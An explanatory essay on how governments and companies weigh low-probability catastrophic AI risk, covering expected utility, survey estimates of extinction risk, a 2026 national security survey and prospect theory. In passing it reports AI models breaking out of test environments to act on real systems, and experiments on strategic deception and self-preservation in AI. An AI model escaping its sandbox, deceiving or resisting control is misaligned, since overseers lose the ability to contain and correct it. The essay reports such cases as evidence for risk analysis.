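# How decision-makers weigh low-probability catastrophic risks from AI

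## The decision officials face and the terms used to describe it

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm on a very large scale, from mass casualties to human extinction. Governments and AI companies have to decide how much to give up now to lower that chance, and they have no past AI catastrophe to learn from. Researchers who study these decisions draw on economics, philosophy and psychology, and most of their terms are decades older than the technology.

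### A certain cost against a 1 percent chance

Suppose a government can either slow AI development, at a guaranteed cost C in lost growth and delayed benefits, or let development continue and run a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe of size L. Assume for now that slowing removes the danger entirely, and that continuing causes no loss unless the catastrophe happens.

Expected value is each outcome's size multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Slowing has an expected value of −C. Continuing has an expected value of (0.01 × −L) + (0.99 × 0), which is −0.01L. A government that decides by expected value should therefore slow down whenever C is less than a hundredth of L. If the nation's wealth is 100 units, slowing costs 1 unit (C) and the catastrophe would cost 90 (L), then continuing has an expected loss of 0.9 units. That is slightly less than the cost of slowing, so the government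 continues.

Many people would balk at that answer, and not necessarily because they are confused. Like expected value, expected utility is a probability-weighted sum, but it measures each outcome by how much it matters to the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula as EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o), where P(o) is the probability of outcome o if the chooser takes act A, and U(o) is that outcome's utility. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that money has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that an extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many. So a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper cannot.

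The same idea reverses the government's choice, even though the probability and size of the disaster stay the same. A common textbook form sets utility equal to the natural logarithm of national wealth, so each halving of wealth lowers utility by the same amount. Slowing takes wealth from 100 to 99, which lowers utility by about 0.010. Continuing carries a 1 percent chance of falling from 100 to 10, which lowers expected utility by about 0.023. Slowing is now clearly better, and the government should be willing to pay up to about 2.3 units for it, two and a half times the expected loss from continuing.

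Two officials can rank every outcome in the same order and still make different choices. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. If the walker values being dry but burdened at 5, being wet at 0, and being dry and unburdened at 10, carrying the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella now scores higher, by 4.4 to 4. So a disagreement over AI policy is not in itself evidence that anyone has misjudged the odds or reasoned badly.

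The example is simplified. If slowing only halves the chance of catastrophe, its benefit is 0.005L, not 0.01L. The harm from delay may also include deaths, because a slower AI industry might find medical treatments later. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), a working paper on how US agencies should treat such dangers, points out that catastrophic risks often lie on both sides of a policy choice.

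To compare C with L, a government needs both in the same unit. Where L consists of deaths, regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death among them. R Street, a Washington think tank, explains that the figure measures willingness to pay for a lower risk of death, not the economic output lost when a person dies, although regulators calculated it from earnings in the 1960s and 1970s. US agencies generally use about $10 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with later adjustments for prices and incomes, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

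In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this arithmetic to AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, Jones calculates, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US output per head, which Gilson (2026), in an article on the research, puts at around $86,000. Extrapolating from small risks to large ones is unreliable, because someone who pays $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk may not have $100,000 to remove a risk a hundred times larger. Jones therefore treats the figure as a rough guide and builds a fuller model, in which spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. But in about a third of the simulations that Gilson describes, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have reduced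 it.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

The discussion so far has taken the 1 percent as given. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where decision-makers can assign probabilities to the outcomes, from what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, where they can name the outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities. A casino faces risk, while John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as examples of uncertainty.

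AI does not fit neatly on either side of Knight's line between risk and uncertainty. Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there have been no AI catastrophes to count. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem goes deeper than the one Knight described, because analysts cannot even list the events whose probabilities they want to estimate. They compare AI with a new drug that might damage the liver. Physicians know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and a trial can estimate its probability at a given dose. With a biological weapon designed with the help of AI, it is unclear what the weapon would be, how an attacker would use it or how large the losses would be. They discuss a 2024 experiment by the research institute RAND in which teams played attackers planning a biological attack, and access to a language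 model made little difference to their plans. That result applies only to the models of that time, and the question has to be asked again for each new model, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial.

Their remedy is to have one group write detailed disaster scenarios and an independent group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. One exercise specified a car bomb spreading radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. This method can identify disasters that no one had imagined before, but it cannot show how many remain unimagined.

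Phillips-Robins rejects the category of "deep uncertainty", at least for policymakers. Officials cannot avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a policy, and every choice amounts to a bet. In the example above, where slowing costs 1 unit and the catastrophe 90, a government that carries on is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 1 in 90, or about 1.1 percent. On this view, officials have probabilities even if they don't admit it, and they should state them openly and improve them. Phillips-Robins quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's reply that a political scientist could certainly be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it.

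Phillips-Robins is right that the choice is unavoidable, but the implied probability is much less informative than it looks. The figure of 1.1 percent holds only if the government is maximizing expected value. If its utility is logarithmic, the same decision to carry on implies that it puts the chance below about 0.44 percent. If ministers are thinking mainly about the next election, the decision implies nothing about what they believe the chance to be. The same problem affects any attempt to infer beliefs from policy.

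In practice officials are often somewhere in between, with a range of estimates but no single number. A range can be enough to decide. If every credible estimate lies between 2 and 30 percent, a government facing the costs above should slow down on either calculation, and if every estimate lies below 0.4 percent, it should not. The decision is harder when the range straddles the break-even point, as 0.1 to 10 percent does. Officials then cannot decide by expected value alone and need a further rule. One candidate is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

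### Who decides

No one person makes the decision in the example. Heads of government can direct the agencies under them, but the executive order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026 shows the limits of that power. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before those models go to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also states that the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing. Any binding rules would have to come from Congress, as NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) points out.

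Legislators control what is compulsory and also write the definitions. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced model will materially contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition gives numerical thresholds for the harm but not for its probability. The law requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could be that dangerous, but lets them choose those thresholds. State legislators may not keep this role. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) discusses the June order alongside a December 2025 order against state AI laws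 and a March 2026 framework that urges Congress to adopt a single federal approach.

Regulators apply the rules to particular companies and models. The European Commission has the strongest power of this kind. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, consolidated text), it may request that a company reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale, or withdraw it from the market. National security officials control access to secret information and, increasingly, the tests. Under Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified assessment of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. In October 2026 the president put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task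 force*). Trump had not said what powers it would have, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026).

Company leaders decide what to build and when to release it, usually before any official has a say. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. But a company that slows down alone faces a worse version of the government's choice, because it accepts the disadvantages of delay while most of the danger remains with its rivals. Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party acts in its own best interest and all end up worse off. He adds that each laboratory can tell itself it should stay in the race because it is safer than the others. A chief executive and a president may therefore face the same 1 percent risk but be able to remove different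 shares of it.

### Three questions that debates run together

An official who declines to slow AI development may think the chance of catastrophe is far below 1 percent, or may accept the 1 percent estimate and consider the risk worth taking. Or the official may hold beliefs and values that favor slowing down, but choose otherwise because of how the options looked at the time. These explanations concern, respectively, how large the risk is, how much risk is acceptable, and how people actually choose.

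Professional risk managers already separate risk analysis from risk evaluation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines analysis as estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, and evaluation as comparing the result with criteria fixed beforehand to determine whether the risk is acceptable. Better evidence can settle a dispute about the analysis, but not about how much danger a society should tolerate in return for faster growth. A scientist who calls a risk "too high" is both estimating the risk and judging it unacceptable.

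Expected utility theory wrongly predicts many real choices, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does not settle whether people ought to follow it. The best-known account of how people actually choose under risk is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are. Prospect theory is one possible explanation of AI policy, along with differences of belief, political incentives and reasonable caution.

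### How low a low probability is

People use "low probability" for anything from one in a billion to one in ten, a hundred-million-fold range. The value of a statistical life gives a sense of the distance. At $10 million a life, and with the same caveat about large risks as before, the sum worth spending per person to remove a chance of death is:

| Chance of death | Sum per person |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1,000,000 |
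| 1 in 100 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in a million | $10 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 cent |

Theories of choice diverge at different points on this scale. Some philosophers hold that a chooser should round very small probabilities down to zero however much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists this proposal among the rivals to expected utility. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances. Particle accelerators illustrate the motive for rounding down, because a few scientists thought the machines had a minute chance of destroying the Earth. If that loss is counted as large enough, even a minute chance of it would justify banning them. Rounding down avoids that conclusion. It is easy to defend when the chance is one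 in a billion but not when it is one in a hundred, since hardly anyone would board an airplane with those odds of crashing.

In the phrase "low-probability catastrophe," "catastrophe" covers almost as wide a range as "low-probability." California's definition starts at harm to more than 50 people, while Phillips-Robins reserves "catastrophic" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent chance of 50 deaths is worth $5 million, and removing the same chance of 10 million deaths is worth $1 trillion.

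## The probabilities officials are given and the risk they say they would accept

The 1 percent chance in the example above was an assumption. Median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction range from under half a percent to about 50 percent, depending on who answered and how the question was worded. Most of these estimates come from AI researchers and forecasters. Surveys of officials are much rarer. A 2026 survey of US national security practitioners is unusual because it covered both how large the risk is and how much risk would be acceptable.

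### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The best-known estimate of the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" is 5 percent. It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, at random. The median answer was 5 percent among the 1,321 people who were given no time limit, and also among the 655 who answered the same question with a limit of 100 years.

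The remaining 661 gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 percent. The groups' answers are inconsistent with each other, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction, so it cannot be more likely to cause extinction than AI advances in general. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but naming a mechanism seems to have doubled the typical answer. Answers also varied widely within each group. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

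Forecasters tend to give much lower figures. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records on matters such as geopolitics) estimated the chance of various disasters. According to Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters.

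People who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard University were at the other extreme. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers. Much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend, though the organizers had also changed the wording of the researchers' question slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

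| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome caused by loss of human control | 10% |
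| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 40–60% range |

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind such differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and the 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements. Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off a system that misbehaves. People who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. If experts are divided in this way, a median across all of them may not represent the views of either group.

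Field's results also show that people can be concerned about a risk without thinking it highly probable. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. The least concerned respondents knew least about AI safety research. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better, but people who are already worried may read more about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship program that Field belonged to.

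### How the wording shapes the answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better than people, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

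The assumption seems to have made little difference. Every respondent received a question that stated it and had to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent. The three questions about extinction did not state the assumption, and their medians were no lower.

Dietterich's other complaint, that few respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis, is harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objected that the questions included no mechanism for extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, defends its method in detail in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, the invitation did not mention risk, and 95 percent of those who began finished. Respondents who had thought little or not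 at all about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. The matching medians are good evidence that worried researchers did not skew the result by volunteering in greater numbers. But they also support Dietterich's complaint, because if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as people who have studied it, the answer probably does not reflect much expertise.

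Grace and colleagues found large wording effects elsewhere in their survey. Respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. In the question about tasks, people who named the year by which they saw an even chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

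The format of the answer can matter even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when respondents answered in percentages and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X". Many people seem to answer 5 percent when they mean "small", so a regulator who multiplies that 5 percent by the value of eight billion lives is giving the number a precision that respondents may not have intended.

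O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 without asking for probabilities. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which respondents answered in their own words. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job loss. The figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers, since "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) were separate categories, but the three together come to at most 8.4 percent.

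O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the focus of AI safety work on long-term, speculative risks, and they separately criticize how the 2023 survey framed its questions. But the results of the two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put a 5 percent chance on extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 survey, misinformation topped a list of 11 concerns, with 86 percent of respondents considering it worthy of substantial or extreme concern. The results do not fit the idea that researchers rank dangers by expected value, because anyone who multiplied probability by size would put a 5 percent chance of extinction far above misinformation. Either most AI researchers do not weigh risks that way, or they do not believe their 5 percent estimate in the way they would believe a forecast of a 5 percent chance of rain.

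### Whether such numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not base decisions on these figures. They argue that a forecaster who wants to persuade a skeptic has to justify the probability. Insurers can point to past accidents. Astronomers have never observed a catastrophic asteroid strike, but they can estimate the chance of one because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither a set of similar past events nor a reliable theory, so they rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters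 put it close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and cash rewards for persuading others.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why track records, the usual way to choose between forecasters, fail for rare events. Suppose two forecasters predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times over. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and the scoring penalty on each is tiny. To be 95 percent confident of telling the two apart, an observer would need on the order of 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another. An observer can therefore learn almost nothing from a superforecaster's record on elections about whether their extinction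 estimate is ten or a thousand times too high.

They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say governments should instead choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, which excludes restrictions on AI development.

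Phillips-Robins gives the usual reply to talk of deep uncertainty, which is that every policy, including inaction, is already a bet on some probability. AI Impacts makes the same point and adds that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever makes the decision. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either.

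The reply succeeds against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about reliability. A burdensome policy whose only benefit is to reduce the risk of extinction does no good if that risk is negligible, so their rule excludes every such policy, just as a government would if it put the probability of extinction at zero. They answer that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to limit freedom. That position is defensible, but it is a judgment about who should bear the harm from a mistake, and unreliable forecasts do not establish it. It is also more persuasive against a ban on releasing models openly than against an inexpensive testing requirement.

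They are right, however, that the surveys are weak evidence. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is below both break-even points in the earlier example (1.1 percent, or 0.44 percent with logarithmic utility), and the AI researchers' 5 percent is above both. An official should therefore carry on if they trust the forecasters and slow down if they trust the researchers, but they have no track record to help them choose between the two groups.

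One alternative is to grade the evidence instead of estimating a probability. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 experiments on eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", mainly because so many of the experiments used artificial settings, and warned that the phrase does not mean "unlikely". The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, and the review covers only systems up to mid-2025. Officials can use such a grade to choose which experiments to fund next, but not to calculate how much growth to give up, because that requires a probability.

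### How the estimates reached the public in September 2026

These figures had circulated for years, mostly among specialists. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher formerly of OpenAI, resigned with a public post accusing the leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

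Other prominent people had given similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and Elon Musk had estimated up to 20 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. These estimates do not all describe the same event. Hubinger's covers only ten years, and Amodei's may include outcomes short of extinction. All of these estimates are also in the upper part of the range of expert opinion. A reader who learned of the subject through this episode would have seen several figures of 10 percent or more and probably not the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

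Axios suggests that people inside a laboratory can use "10 percent" as shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. Members of the public compared it with the risks they accept from airplanes, medicines and nuclear reactors, and a 10 percent risk is intolerable by that standard. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was convening a briefing for senators on the dangers of AI. The episode produced no new evidence about the size of the risk, but many more voters now knew that people building the technology took extinction seriously, which may have made the estimates politically harder to ignore.

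### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of officials began with general questions about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and in 2023, after it, with 524 and 504 respondents respectively. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent, and support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent.

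Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more willing to regulate it. In 2023, 84 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans supported regulation. General attitudes to government probably explain more of that gap than differences in belief about AI do. Beliefs may still have contributed to the rise in support over time, since support grew in both parties as officials became more pessimistic about AI.

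In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 57 percent of the officials thought they were unlikely to face AI-related decisions in the next few years, and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make them.

### What national security practitioners said in 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, put more direct questions to people closer to national policy (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). It sent 350 invitations through professional networks and followed up on other people whom participants suggested. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 people completed the survey, 16 in interviews and the rest online. Each was offered $150. (Field's survey also had 111 respondents, but they were a different group.)

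About 87 percent of the group were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. Of these, 47 percent had worked in the Department of Defense and 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President. The group included former under secretaries and retired generals.

The report's foreword compares their position with that of the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to consider the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then whether to go ahead anyway. The survey accordingly covered both the odds of bad outcomes and the level of risk respondents would accept. Respondents entered a number for loss of control, but chose among ranges for catastrophe, extinction and acceptable risk, with divisions at points such as 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent. The report describes the questions but does not print their full wording.

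| What respondents estimated or chose | Answers |
|---|---|
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents chose 10% or more |
| Probability that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | A majority chose less than 1% |
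| Risk of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% chose less than 1%; 26% chose 5% or more, including 12% who chose 20% or more; 24% were too uncertain to give a limit |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe with the same person's limit. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 25 (45 percent) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 (16 percent) in the same range, and 22 (39 percent) in a lower one. The Institute for Security and Technology's headline combines the first two groups, and its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes them as "a majority of national security experts" who see the risk as at or above their tolerance.

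The 34 people behind that headline are 61 percent of those who answered both questions but only 31 percent of everyone surveyed. The true share for the whole group could be anywhere from 31 percent, if the 55 who did not answer both would all have put the risk below their limit, to 80 percent, if they would all have put it at or above. There is no reason to think the people who gave no limit resemble those who did. Some may see the risk as a case of Knightian uncertainty, in which no number could be meaningful, while others may not have wanted to commit themselves.

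The nine people who chose the same range both times are also hard to classify, because the report describes the question about acceptable risk in two ways. In the text, the question asks for the most risk that society should accept. In the caption to the chart of answers, it asks what level of risk would make the pursuit of AI leadership unacceptable. If someone chose 1 to 5 percent both times, the risk might still be within their limit under the first description, but under the second it has already reached a level they reject. Without these nine people, the majority falls to 45 percent.

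The coarse ranges also cause a problem at the bottom of the scale. Anyone who chose "below 1 percent" as their limit and thought the risk was at least 1 percent counts as over the limit, whether by a tenth of a percentage point or by fifty points. More than a third of all respondents chose that limit. It also sounds like the most responsible answer, which may have influenced the people who answered in interviews.

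The median estimate of the chance of losing control of AI was 33 percent. The institute's press release wrongly presents this as a third of respondents expecting to lose control. Respondents may also have had different events in mind. In July and August 2026, after the survey had closed, several companies and a UK government institute disclosed that AI models had broken out of their test environments and acted on real computer systems. By a loose definition, AI had already operated outside human control. The press release describes a much stricter scenario, in which there is no way to regain control. Most respondents put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people below 10 percent, so many of them evidently do not think that losing control would necessarily lead to mass death.

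The institute's sample was not random, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it probably contains too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. About 85 percent of respondents worked professionally on AI risks and opportunities. Drawing more people from the same networks would not remove this bias, although the foreword suggests that having more than 100 respondents guarded against bias in either direction. The Harvard audience shows how far self-selection can shift an estimate. Even in a random sample of 56 people, a result of 61 percent would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the true figure could be below half.

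The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the work, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, so it is not a neutral party. Its funding does not show that anyone slanted the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute helped develop them, and some results are inconvenient for a campaign, such as the majority who put the probability of extinction below 1 percent. The funder is more likely to have influenced who accepted an invitation and which finding became the headline.

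Even if we take the answers at face value, we can't infer what someone would do about a risk above their limit. The catastrophe question covered AI developed anywhere, while the question about limits asked how much risk respondents would accept in exchange for American leadership. A respondent could find the risk intolerable and also believe that an American slowdown would leave most of it in place. That may be why respondents to the same survey did not strongly favor caution. Asked to balance the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent chose "balanced", 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent leaned toward speed.

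The Department of Defense, where many of the respondents had worked, had already written in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The officials who approved that sentence may have thought catastrophe less likely than the survey's respondents did, or feared losing to China more. They would also have to answer for their decision, whereas the respondents were giving confidential opinions.

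## How prospect theory turns a small chance of catastrophe into a choice

Prospect theory's own numbers imply that an official who accepts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from AI will mostly be cautious, although the theory is best known for finding that people gamble to avoid a loss. That finding seems to explain why some governments press on with AI because they fear falling behind.

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) divides a choice into two phases, in which people first edit the options into a simpler form, then evaluate them and take the one that scores highest. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the evaluation phase to handle any number of outcomes and estimated its parameters from an experiment.

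### Editing the options

When people edit a choice, they combine outcomes that seem alike, cancel features that the options share and discard parts that look negligible. A minister might group delayed medicines and lost tax revenue as "the downsides of slowing AI", and classify both extinction and a disaster that kills 10 million people as "catastrophe". The minister might also round 1 percent to "a small chance", or ignore it altogether.

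Editing can lead people to choose something they would reject if they saw it whole. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 150 students two decisions on the same page. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73 percent) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent made the opposite pair of choices, which gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better in either case. When another 86 students saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. Governments also tend to decide on chip exports, testing rules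 and research funding separately, and could end up with a combination that nobody would have chosen as a package.

People's choices also depend on how dangers are grouped. The 1981 paper describes an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20 to 10 percent. People liked the vaccine more when told it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains than when told it worked in half of all cases. If people judge AI policy the same way, a rule that completely prevents one named danger, such as AI-designed pathogens, will look better than a rule that reduces every danger and lowers the total risk by the same amount.

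### Fixing the reference point

Changing the wording can move the reference point. In the 1981 paper's most famous problem, the United States is preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, with two programs to choose from. One group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read the same two programs described by how many people would die.

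| How the problem described the outcomes | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved: 72% chose it | One-third chance that 600 are saved: 28% |
| Lives lost | 400 die: 22% chose it | Two-thirds chance that 600 die: 78% |

Both rows offer the same certain option and the same gamble. The words "will be saved" set the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "will die" sets it at zero deaths, so every victim is a loss. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

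Outside an experiment, nobody supplies the wording, and the reference point can vary. According to Tversky and Kahneman, it is usually a state people are used to, but social norms, expectations or an aspiration can also set it. They mention that credit card companies asked for the higher card price to be presented as the normal price, with a discount for cash, because customers mind a surcharge more than a missed discount. Similarly, more people accept a sure loss in place of a larger probable one when the sure loss is called an insurance premium. Slowing AI could be described as accepting a sure loss or as paying an insurance premium.

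People may also keep an outdated reference point. A gambler who is $140 down before the last race can see a $10 bet on a long shot as a risk of losing $10 or as a chance to break even. The theory implies that gamblers take more risks when they see the bet the second way, and long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. By the same reasoning, a government that still measures its position from a technological lead it has lost would take more risks to regain it.

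### Valuing gains and losses

With the reference point fixed, each outcome gets a value. The formula from 1992 is:

- for a gain of x, v = x^0.88
- for a loss of x, v = −2.25 × x^0.88

The figure of 2.25 is λ, which measures loss aversion. A gain of $100 scores 57.5 and a loss of $100 scores −129.5. In the experiment, people typically accepted a coin toss that could lose them $100 only if they could win $202. The exponent of 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, so losing $200 scores −238, which is less than twice as bad as losing $100.

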